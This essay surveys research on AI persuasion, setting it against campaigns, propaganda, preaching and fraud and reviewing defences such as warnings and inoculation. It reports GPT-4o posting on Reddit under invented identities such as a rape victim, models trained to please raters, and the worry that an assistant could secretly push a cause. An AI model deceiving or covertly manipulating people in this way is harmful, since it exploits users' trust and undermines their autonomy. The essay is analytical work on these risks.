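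Some kinds of feedback are easier to collect, but they measure something other than persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected 1.57 million pairs of promotional tweets. Each pair came from one author and had similar content, but one tweet had far more likes. The project's researchers trained a small model on these pairs to improve weak tweets, and it outperformed GPT-4 at this. But people tend to like what they already agree with, so a model trained on likes may learn to please readers rather than change their minds.

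A model can also take the place of human readers in training. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train a small Llama model to persuade a larger one. The small model became more persuasive, but still less so than the leading models. Simulated readers cost almost nothing, so training can run for many rounds, but a trick that works on a language model may not work on a person.

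### Diminishing returns from more facts

In their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI moved opinions 4.2 points further when it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation than when they restricted it to about 12. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If the number of claims accounts for the whole difference, and the effect grows with the logarithm of that number, as in the researchers' own analysis, each doubling adds 4.2 ÷ 1.6, or about 2.6 points.

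The next 2.6 points would then take 74 claims, and the 2.6 after that would take 148. To gain 10 points, the AI would need more than 500 claims. At its usual 50 or so words per claim, that is about 27,000 words, the length of a short book. Most people would stop reading long before the end, and the model would probably have run out of true claims to make by then. These figures are rough because they extrapolate the curve well beyond the data, but the shape is plausible.

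Returns also diminish with model size, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding the same 1.6 points, and the gain from picking the best of many drafts flattens too. A curve of this kind has no ceiling, but each further point takes more computing power or more drafts than the last.

### The dispute over an upper limit

In an October 2023 post, quoted in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Lee (2023), *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, soon reported the remark. Part of the dispute since then is about what "superhuman" means. Models are already superhuman if the word means more persuasive than the best people in a written conversation about policy. Hackenburg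 and colleagues predicted in their *Science* paper that AI might outdo elite persuaders because it can produce information almost instantly, and their later experiments confirmed it. But no experiment has come close to showing that models are superhuman in the sense of being able to talk most people into almost anything.

People who expect the stronger kind can point out that the models that beat the debaters were commercial products following instructions, and nobody had trained them for that contest through repeated feedback. More importantly, nobody has trained a model on readers' emotional responses at scale. The training described above used opinion ratings, likes or simulated readers. The nearest precedent that Dalmiere and colleagues describe is a 2022 system whose training rewarded emotion along with persuasion, politeness and other qualities, but its models were tiny by current standards.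 Researchers already know how to record goosebumps in people listening to poems. A company with millions of users could also see which verses people reread, save and send to friends, and train a model to write more of them. Gorgias and Plato thought the real danger was stirring speech, so the modest results for factual argument may be little evidence about that danger.

Training might also make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it. In the interview with Cowen, Altman said he worried less about chatbots that cause delusions in a few vulnerable people than about one model that much of the world talks to. He said such a model might subtly convince its users of something nobody chose as it keeps learning from them. Sharma and colleagues found that users more often gave a thumbs up to the riskier conversations with Claude. This makes Altman's concern more plausible, because a company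 that trained on those ratings would reinforce the riskier behavior.

Altman also quoted a warning someone had given him about people who think propaganda doesn't work on them: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." No failed attempt at persuasion could refute this, but it implies that tailoring messages to each person should make them more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, tailoring added less than half a point. However, those models had only people's age, politics, stated reasons and similar details, and a chatbot that someone has confided in for years would have much more information.

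Cowen answered that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Evidence from human persuaders gives him some support. The tournament winners who faced the AI moved opinions only 2.5 points further than ordinary online workers, and some of that gain may have come from practice and larger prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that true ability within each group of human persuaders varied by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If eloquence were very powerful, a few people should have been far more persuasive than the rest. The AI's lead came with a large amount of information, and when it was held to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

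If the limit on persuasion lies in the persuader, similar results among humans don't show how persuasive AI could become, just as the similar speeds of human sprinters don't show how fast a car can go. But the limit may lie in the audience, and then a better persuader can't do much about it. A reader gives a poem a minute or two whoever wrote it, and many people will never see it. Someone who has built her life around a religion also has friends, habits and memories that support it, and a text would have to outweigh them all. The 26-point shift among people who initially disagreed shows that disagreement alone is little protection, but they disagreed about policies, and few of them had staked much on those.

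Sceptics can also argue that rival persuaders will use the same tools. When both sides of a campaign have equally good models, much of the effect may cancel out, just as a second conversation undid belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the advantage might then pass to the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Rivals also need to be heard, and a poem sent by a friend, unlike a television debate, usually comes without a reply from the other side.

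It would also be harder to train a model to change what people do than what they think. Changes in opinion hardly predicted signatures in the petition experiments, so a model trained with a reward model for opinion change could keep getting better at changing opinions without getting more people to act. In those experiments, the best of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared beat the average by only about 4 points, and some of that lead was probably luck. If other ways of prompting action differ as little, choosing the best one won't help much. Developers could train a model directly on donations or signatures, but acts that demand a lot of people are rare, so the feedback would be noisy.

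For arguments about policy, sceptics of large gains in persuasive power seem to have the better case. Every method researchers have measured brings smaller returns the further it is pushed, and the weakest models gained the most. For emotional writing, neither side has much evidence, because nobody has run the experiments that would provide it.

Two experiments could help separate the two views. Researchers could train a model to elicit donations or chills for ten rounds and test the poems from every round on new readers. If the tenth round added as much as the first, a nearby limit would seem unlikely. They could also repeat the contest with coached debaters every year, using the same stances and holding each new model to human length and speed. If the models started level with the debaters and then pulled steadily ahead, that would mean they were getting better with words, whereas a lasting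 tie would suggest that the format or the audience sets the limit.

Researchers could also test whether training makes models better at changing convictions that people have held for years and made sacrifices for. If training helped there as much as it does on taxes, settled commitments would protect people less than sceptics believe. Another experiment could have equally persuasive models argue opposite sides to the same person, to see whether the effects cancel out or the side that speaks last wins.

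The ten-round test would be the most informative but also the hardest to justify, because a team that ran it successfully would have built the persuasive system people fear.

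## Comparison with propaganda, preaching, advertising and fraud

Political parties, churches, governments and swindlers have long tried to persuade people in the ways now feared from AI, and researchers have measured some of these attempts outside the laboratory. In ordinary life, people can ignore a message, hear a reply to it or forget it before they act, so these cases are a useful check on experiments with paid participants. We can compare them with AI by how large the effect was, how long it lasted, how many people the message reached and at what cost, whether the audience could tell who was speaking, and whether anyone could reply.

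### Campaign contact

American election campaigns provide the most careful measurements, because they can contact a random selection of voters and compare them with voters they left alone. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and added nine of their own with a national door-to-door canvassing organisation. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. They are less certain of this for television and online advertising, which fewer experiments have tested, than for post, phone calls and doorstep visits.

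Campaigns that spoke to voters many months before an election and surveyed them immediately afterward often found an effect, but it faded before election day. When they used the same methods close to the election, they usually found no effect even at first. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard the arguments on both sides, and the party label next to each name settles most choices. Campaign contact did change votes in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, and in ballot measures on a single policy.

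The contact itself seems to have had no effect on the average person who received it. Rival campaigns don't explain the zero, because the researchers picked voters at random and a rival would not have known which ones to target in reply.

In rare cases, campaigns did change votes by telling carefully chosen voters about a candidate's unusually unpopular position. Working America, which ran the doorstep visits, experimented early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition. The method resembles testing a hundred poems and keeping the best, except that the campaign selected the audience instead of the text. It didn't work in every election, and Kalla and Broockman think only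 campaigns with considerable resources can do it.

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions immediately after a conversation about a policy, with no party label attached and no opponent present. Ordinary campaign contact also shifts opinions under those conditions, so a large effect is weak evidence that AI would succeed where canvassers fail. The experiments by Lin and colleagues are better evidence because they tested preferences between candidates, but they did not measure votes.

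### Rallies and radio

People who fear the power of speech often think of Adolf Hitler. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 of his public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933. They estimate a total attendance of at least 4.5 million, or about 10,000 per appearance, although some people must have gone more than once. The Nazi party's share of the vote grew from less than 3 per cent in 1928 to more than 37 per cent in July 1932.

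The party sent Hitler to areas where it expected to gain votes, so comparing areas he visited with areas he didn't would exaggerate the effect of his speeches. Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely he was to visit each area from factors such as the number of voters, the party's local strength and the distance to the nearest airfield. They then matched areas he visited with similar areas he didn't, and compared how the Nazi vote changed between elections. They left out areas next to those he visited because people there could have travelled to hear him or heard about the speech from friends.

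Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect in the parliamentary elections. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, when they gained him one to two percentage points in the areas where he spoke, according to the popular science site IFLScience. That campaign lasted only a month, and his opponent, the 84-year-old Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances.

This method can detect only the local effect of a visit. If newspaper reports of Hitler's speeches raised the Nazi vote equally in places he visited and places he did not, the comparison would have missed it. The study also can't separate people who heard him from their neighbours. Even so, if his speeches had bewitched audiences in the way Gorgias described, one would expect some trace of it in the towns where he spoke. Selb and Munzert also cite research on radio. Stations were mostly hostile to the Nazis until they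 took power, and places with better reception gave the party less support before 1933. Those places gave it more support soon afterwards, when the party controlled broadcasts.

Radio also played a part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The station RTLM, founded by extremists from the Hutu majority, called for the extermination of the Tutsis. To estimate how much violence the station caused, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared radio reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. The comparison relied on Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals in some villages but not others for reasons that have little to do with politics.

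During the Rwandan genocide, a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage by RTLM, a radio station that called for the killing of Tutsi, was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more participation in the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or a tenth of the total, to the station. Reception of another station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, so the result isn't due to radio in general. The effect was larger in villages where fewer people could read.

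Much of the effect seems to have spread from person to person. About 77,000 people were prosecuted for organised violence, mostly by militias. He attributes the participation of 6,000 of them to broadcasts in their own village and of 16,000 to broadcasts in neighbouring villages. This fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the station persuaded a few local leaders who then recruited other people in person. The broadcasts also made clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property. Some listeners may have joined in because of what they now expected to gain or avoid, without any change in their values.

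Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, disputes the estimate. Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, and Danning argues this is a poor guide to who listened. Studies of broadcasting elsewhere checked reception against surveys or radio subscriptions, but there was no such check for Rwanda. In the typical local area, the signal reached only a tenth of the land. Danning also found that adding radio reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of violence in areas left out of the calculation. He points out that the station sometimes announced where particular victims could be found. Militias may have crossed into neighbouring areas to hunt them, which would explain the spread of violence between villages without anyone being persuaded.

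Danning's doubts make the figure of 51,000 look much less certain, but his test doesn't prove that the station had no effect. A cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence could easily fail to improve predictions when villages differ in many other ways. According to Good Authority's summary, the political scientist Scott Straus argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, and both sets of results are compatible with that. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, the other nine tenths of participation had other causes.

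Danning cites a study of Nazi radio that bears more directly on whether words can turn people against their values. Anti-Semitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and reduced them where anti-Semitism had been low. The broadcasts seem to have made people act on hatreds that were already common around them, much as the petition experiments got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause.

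### Preaching

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, reached tens of millions of Americans with his radio programme in the 1930s. He first supported Franklin Roosevelt and later turned against him, so researchers can look for the effect of the change. Tianyi Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used differences in signal strength caused by the landscape, as Yanagizawa-Drott did. One standard deviation more exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics and lasted after Coughlin went off the air. Places that heard more of him in the late 1930s were also more likely to form a branch of a pro-Nazi organisation, and they bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

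Two points is a lot compared with the zero that Kalla and Broockman found. Coughlin spoke to the same listeners for years, and many already trusted him as a priest of their own church, whereas a modern canvasser is a stranger who talks to a voter once. The elections and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that a familiar voice can achieve more than a single well-made message.

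A single event can also change behaviour if the speaker has enough authority. When Pope John Paul II visited Brazil in October 1991, his speeches dealt prominently with contraception and family life. A health survey of women in the north-east of the country happened to be under way in the weeks before, during and after the visit. Vittorio Bassi and Imran Rasul (2017), in *Persuasion: A Case Study of Papal Influences on Fertility-Related Beliefs and Behavior*, found that intentions to use contraception fell by more than 40 per cent compared with the weeks before, and unprotected sex became about 30 per cent more frequent. Nine months later, births rose by the equivalent of 1.6 per cent more children that year.

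This is one of the few cases in which researchers followed the effect of speeches from an intention to an act with lasting consequences. However, women who had a child soon after the visit did not end up with more children in total. The speeches changed when people had children, but seem not to have changed their long-term plans for family size. We also can't say that the Pope led these women to act against their values. A Catholic who wanted both to avoid pregnancy and to follow her church already had two conflicting values, and the visit made one of them more prominent for a while, as the flood poem did for Ana.

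### Verse in recruitment

Jihadist movements are probably the best-documented modern example of using poetry to win people over to violence. Elisabeth Kendall, a scholar of Arabic who has done fieldwork in Yemen, describes in *Yemen's al-Qa'ida and Poetry as a Weapon of Jihad* (2016) how al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch regularly printed verse in its Arabic magazine. She argues that poetry suits the purpose because it ties a new movement to an old and respected tradition. It stirs emotion and is easy to memorise and recite, so it can spread by word of mouth among people who have no internet connection or can't read.

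Nobody has measured how many people the poems recruited. A researcher would need to know who heard them, who joined, and how many would have joined anyway because of a cousin in the movement, a local grievance or a wage. People who already sympathise are the most likely to read such a magazine, so a recruit may carry a poem because he was committed before he read it, not because it persuaded him. Verse may also do more to keep members loyal than to attract new ones.

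Kendall's account still supports the limited point that militants who want to influence people put effort into poetry, and that they use it together with a cause, a community and a shared tradition. A model could imitate the metre and the classical allusions, but it can't supply fighters who recite the poem together in the evening. It is an open question whether an outsider's poems would work in such a movement if its members didn't know where the poems came from.

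### Fraud and high-control groups

Romance fraud is a clearer example of people acting against what they value. Suppose a man calling himself Daniel writes to Ana on a dating site. He asks about her day every morning for two months, sends her poems and remembers her children's birthdays. He suggests keeping the relationship private for now because her sister would not understand. Then he says he needs 900 euros for an operation, and she sends him her rent money.

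None of Daniel's messages is very persuasive on its own. If he had asked for the money on the first day, Ana would have deleted the message, however beautifully he wrote it. He succeeds because daily contact builds trust and keeping the relationship secret cuts her off from people who might have warned her. She is loyal and generous towards someone who doesn't exist, so in this version of her story she acts on a false belief.

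High-control groups, which most people call cults, regulate what their members read, whom they meet and how they spend their days. A member often hears the same teaching every day from people who have become her only friends. Members may give away their savings or stop speaking to their parents, and some come to approve of having done so. Such cases are closer to the version in which Ana's values change over a year.

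Even intensive religious recruitment can fail with most people. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church (the Moonies) in the London area in 1979. She reports in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that about nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within two years. The attendees had been interested enough to come, and members had days to talk to them face to face. If that was not enough for nine in ten, an isolated text seems very unlikely to bring about the same change in someone who came across it by accident.

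Labour is the main limit on fraud and high-control groups. A swindler can keep up only so many affectionate conversations at once, and a group needs members to spend whole weekends with each recruit. A model can write to thousands of people every morning and keep track of all their birthdays. So even if its messages are no better than a competent swindler's, AI may matter more in fraud and high-control groups than in political campaigns, because it can give people prolonged attention with little human labour.

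### The cost of persuading one voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of political persuasion by chatbot. They put it at between $48 and $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional advertising.

In one experiment, 5,198 Americans either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support for this by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a newer model.

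Because people at home can look away from an advertisement, unlike people in an experiment, the researchers assumed that it keeps only 1 per cent of its effect in real life. The lasting gain of 5 points then becomes 0.05 points, or one person in every 2,000 who see it. At $50 per 1,000 views, 2,000 views cost $100.

The researchers estimated the cost of using the chatbot by recruiting people to talk to it in three ways. Each conversation cost $3.68 through advertisements on Meta's platforms, $2.64 when the advertisements also offered a dollar for taking part, and $2.39 through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. They assumed that these conversations had the full effect of 5 percentage points, so that one in 20 persuaded someone. The cost per person persuaded was therefore about $74, $53 and $48.

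The comparison depends almost entirely on the assumption that advertisements keep 1 per cent of their effect outside an experiment, which was the lowest estimate Chen and colleagues received from 12 experts. The median estimate, 14 per cent, would lower the cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertisements would be cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if they kept more than about 2 per cent of their effect. The chatbot was assumed to keep all of its effect, although people who came from the Meta advertisements seemed less engaged than those from Prolific. The "voters" in the calculation are people who came to support a tuition policy. Nobody measured whether they changed their vote, and Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero suggests that few would have done so in a general election.

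Newer models have done better in this comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, the models raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. They also raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign video. The minimum wage comparison is less secure because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for the new participants.

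These gains would lower the cost of a chatbot, but it may still cost more than an advertisement. If a conversation is now 2.3 times as persuasive as an advertisement, as the minimum-wage figures suggest, and its lasting effect has grown in proportion, the lowest estimate falls from $48 to about $21. That is still three times the cost of an advertisement under the median expert's assumption. The conversations also took more of people's time. The models wrote a median of 614 words, while the videos lasted at most a minute.

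The Yale experiments also gave mixed support to the finding that facts make a model persuasive. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rely on information raised its effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Urging people to take a concrete step, such as calling their representative, was associated with larger changes of opinion, but citing sources and numbers was not. The researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so the models may have urged action mainly on people who were already changing their minds.

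### Attention

The other obstacle for a chatbot is getting people to talk to it. Of the roughly 8,250 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation, 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, and that reaching every active American user of Prolific would gain 5,500. A month of advertising on YouTube could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes even if the advertisements kept only 1 per cent of their effect.

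In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models can persuade people in experiments, which he calls the "easy" part. His central argument is that it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Researchers get participants' attention by paying them to sit down and talk, which a campaign can't do for a whole country.

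The argument is convincing for political parties and foreign governments, which start with no audience, but less so for companies whose chatbots people already use. Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading assistants in March 2025, and the number has certainly grown since. People who ask an assistant about a rash, a quarrel or a ballot paper are already giving it their attention, so whoever controls the assistant, or manages to tamper with it, would not have to buy that attention. Chen, Kalla and Le warn about this kind of capture, and the 2025 paper includes a prediction that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

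Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that a conversation with a chatbot, unlike a television commercial, is private, so journalists, watchdogs and political opponents can't object to it. Its example is a nurse who has told her employer's AI system about her divorce and debts. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at reduced pay, and she asks the system whether to take them. She knows she is talking to a machine, but she can't tell whose interests it serves.

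We don't know how much power this gives anyone. No published experiment has had an assistant secretly promote a cause to people who have used it for years, and people who trust an assistant on medicine or cooking may not follow it on politics. The difficulty of getting attention therefore seems to be a real limit for most persuaders and a much weaker one for a few very large companies. Simon's other point, that settled views are hard to change, applies to both.

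The table compares conversations with AI and the older cases.

| Case | Measured effect | Reach | Duration | Can the audience see who is speaking? | Can others answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact in US general elections | About zero on average | Most voters | Early effects fade before election day | Yes | Yes |
| Hitler's rallies | Negligible, except 1 to 2 points in one runoff | At least 4.5 million attendances | Not measured beyond the next election | Yes | Less in the runoff than in other elections |
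| RTLM in Rwanda | About 10% of perpetrators (disputed) | Wherever hills did not block the signal | The station broadcast until the genocide ended | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Coughlin's broadcasts | 2 points off Roosevelt's vote per standard deviation of exposure | Tens of millions | Years | Yes | Yes, on other programmes |
| Papal visit to Brazil | 1.6% more births that year | Much of the country | Total family size did not change | Yes | Yes |
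| Romance fraud | Not measured, but losses can be severe | One victim per conversation | Until the victim finds out | No | No, if the victim keeps it secret |
| Conversation with AI about a policy | 14 to 20 points immediately | Under 1% of those invited by an advertisement | Much of it fades within weeks | The machine, but not who instructs it | Only the user |

The numbers in the second column are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the cases. In the other columns, an assistant with a hidden purpose looks more like the swindler than the campaign. Its user may talk to it every day, nobody else hears the conversation, and the user can't see who gave it instructions. A published poem is closer to the older public cases because anyone can read and criticise it, though its author may be hidden.

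### AI in recent elections

Campaigns and governments have used AI in many elections. Hindustan Times' *Could AI tilt the outcome of elections?* reports that AI played some part in four out of five of the 2024 elections in a database compiled by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of academics. The panel attributed 25 per cent of cases to local political groups and 20 per cent to foreign actors, and could not trace the origin of the material in 46 per cent. More than two thirds of the recorded uses were harmful, such as a fake video of a Bangladeshi candidate withdrawing from her race. In Romania, the constitutional court noted the use of AI in the interference campaign that led it to annul the presidential election. The database does not show whether any of this changed how people voted.

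AI Snake Oil's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined a smaller collection from the same year and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates, for example, had openly used AI to translate their speeches. The essay argues that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Like Simon, it considers distribution the real obstacle, because AI lowers the cost of producing false content but not of spreading it. The panel probably found a much higher share of harmful uses because its collection and definitions were different.

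The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested AI advertising on a far larger scale. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements. Spending to promote such ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes another in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hides with other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse labelled "definitely not communism". More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, but Talarico and El-Sayed both won.

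Strategists and voters offered explanations for the apparent failure. Many of the advertisements were too absurd to believe, and Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, said that the ones that work are often true stories told by real people. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Texas, remembered that the ones he saw seemed obviously fake, but not what they were about. He thinks a campaign that uses AI advertisements doesn't care about what it is making. Readers similarly penalize stories labelled as AI-written, but Leverenz also thought less of the people who paid for the work.

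The election results are poor evidence about the advertisements. Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, so Republican candidates would probably have lost many of these races whatever they broadcast. Some might have lost by more without the advertisements. To find out whether an advertisement moved one voter in a hundred, a campaign would have to show it to a random group of about 39,000 people and compare them with as many others who didn't see it. This assumes that about half of each group already favours the candidate and that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Neither report mentions such a test.

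The midterms are also weak evidence about AI's skill with words. The advertisements were mostly altered photographs and invented scenes, which a campaign could have produced with actors and a larger budget, and viewers could not reply to them. They tested whether cheap production wins votes, whereas the experiments had tested conversation. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI advertisements to be as good as any others by 2028, and indistinguishable from them. Even if he is right, advertisements of any kind rarely change votes in a general election.

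Foreign influence operations fared no better, as far as anyone can tell. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but apparently with minimal effort. CNA reports that the analysis firm Graphika examined three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they got came from within their own circles. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, cautions that some operations may not have come to light, partly because the people they targeted have reason to keep quiet. Simon worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions than about lost elections, and argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that this loss could do damage even if AI never decides a vote.

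Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that models beat expert humans in studies but finds no evidence of comparable effects in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch defines persuasion to include much more than argument, such as building relationships, writing books and founding religions, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments. The absence of visible effects is evidence against large effects, since a machine that could talk most people into anything would have been hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against small effects or effects in private conversations, because few people can observe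 them.

Linch also describes a case in which AI did seem to persuade people outside a laboratory. Researchers from Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post comments on a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model's accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. They changed minds more successfully than 98 per cent of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, human raters had placed the same model's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile.

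The experiment can't separate the effect of these invented lives from the effect of the arguments. The forum also removed the obstacle that Simon describes, because its users had come to read attempts to persuade them. But the readers believed they were hearing from people with relevant experience, and the researchers had not told them otherwise. The same model that wrote about a trauma it never had could write a poem about one, and readers on a forum for grieving parents or lonely people would have come there to be moved.

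## What protects readers

Reddit users who read the Zurich researchers' comments might have been harder to persuade if they had known that an AI model wrote them to change minds. Ways to protect readers are to tell them this, alter the text, restrict the model or outlaw certain uses. Most of the evidence comes from arguments rather than poetry.

### Warnings

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave an opinion before and after talking to a model instructed to change it. Some first read the warning, a paragraph explaining that models can sound confident without being accurate, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing with either facts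 or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, such as whether more emphasis on traditional family ties would reduce the country's problems.

Without the warning, opinions moved 8.4 points on average towards the model's side. The warning reduced this movement by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60) and did not noticeably lower people's trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The warning's effect looks smaller in points, at 1.8 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where it was only borderline statistically significant.

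The models usually argued against a person's starting opinion, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer the same question again. Some of the 8.4 points is therefore probably not persuasion. This drift would affect warned and unwarned people alike, so the warning may have cut the real persuasion by more than half. But people who have just read that a model might manipulate them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds.

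People in the experiments read the warning once, right before a conversation. If a warning appeared on every chat window, people would soon stop noticing it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in models' output, cites research on how the brain gets used to security warnings.

The warning worked much better than the AI-authorship label that Gallegos and colleagues tested, which reduced persuasion by about a point at most. One likely reason is that the label disclosed only who had written the message, while the warning disclosed a possible motive. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on the theory that people resist once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. If this theory is right, a warning would add little to a poem that openly asks for donations. It would matter more for a poem that hides its purpose, but somebody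 other than the persuader would have to give it.

The warning's effect also didn't vary detectably across topics or between factual and emotional appeals. The comparison between those appeals is the closest the experiments come to testing verse. Telling people to attend only to the meaning similarly reduced the advantage of rhymed proverbs over unrhymed ones, though less clearly in Croatian than in English.

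### Inoculation

Inoculation gives people practice with weakened forms of persuasion. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. A lesson might show an advertisement claiming that anyone who doesn't donate today doesn't care about children, then explain that this is a false choice because a person can care and give next week or to someone else. The lesson is meant to help people recognise the same trick later in a subtler form.

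*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found inoculation protected people across many subjects, even against arguments it had not covered. It also describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos as YouTube ads and reached about 5.4 million users. The videos gave weak examples of emotional language, false choices and scapegoating.

The trial reached a very large audience for a psychological experiment, but it tested whether viewers could recognise a technique, which is easier than resisting it when a friend shares a moving post. The protection from a single video also generally fades over weeks or months unless something refreshes it.

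Inoculation may also work less well against AI because the videos teach people to spot tricks, whereas models gained most of their measured advantage in argument by supplying many factual claims. People who learned to spot every trick in the videos could still be persuaded by many plausible statistics.

Poems pose a different problem because most of them rely on emotional language. Readers who learned to distrust that language would be safer from swindlers but would get less from an elegy. A more useful lesson would teach them to ask what the feeling is about and whether that thing is real, which is a modern form of Aristotle's check.

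*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need to experience the ways AI goes wrong, because being told about them is not enough. Orchinik and Rand's result is some evidence against this, since their paragraph of plain information halved the effect, at least for the next few minutes. Practice may still protect people for longer. A direct comparison would give one group the paragraph and another a practice conversation with a manipulative model, then test both a month later.

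### Checking and waiting

Watching for false claims is a weak defence in a conversation with a model, because people in the experiments with expert persuaders could hardly tell when their partner had made things up. Checking every claim is also impractical, since at two minutes each, the 37 or so claims in a typical conversation would take more than an hour. Even a careful checker could be misled by true statements chosen to suggest something false.

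Checking facts is much more promising when a poem asks for money, because the decision usually depends on one or two of them, such as whether the flood happened and whether the fund is a registered charity. Ana could look these up in less time than it takes to reread the poem. This would protect her from acting on a false belief, but it would not help if the story were true and she forgot the rent while reading it.

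Waiting might help her more. The only evidence is indirect and comes from how the effects of talking to a model faded over weeks and months. Nobody measured opinions after one night, which is about as long as most people would wait. If the feeling fades faster than the opinion, a day might be enough for Ana to think of the landlord again. If she is weak-willed, it would also give her a calmer moment to act on the judgment she already holds.

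But a delay can't help someone whose values have changed over a year, and it gives little protection against a swindler who writes every morning and can use the extra day to apply more pressure. It also holds up aid when the appeal is honest, and people stranded on a roof need help now. A charity could reduce that problem by taking the money immediately and offering refunds for a week. An experiment could randomly assign donors to this arrangement, and the share who asked for refunds would roughly measure how many regretted giving.

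### Labels and limits on length

Labels that disclose AI authorship are easy to require but hard to make effective. They slightly lower people's ratings of stories and poems, and have had small or inconsistent effects on how persuasive people find arguments. They also depend on the persuader's honesty, so a charity will probably comply but a romance scammer will not.

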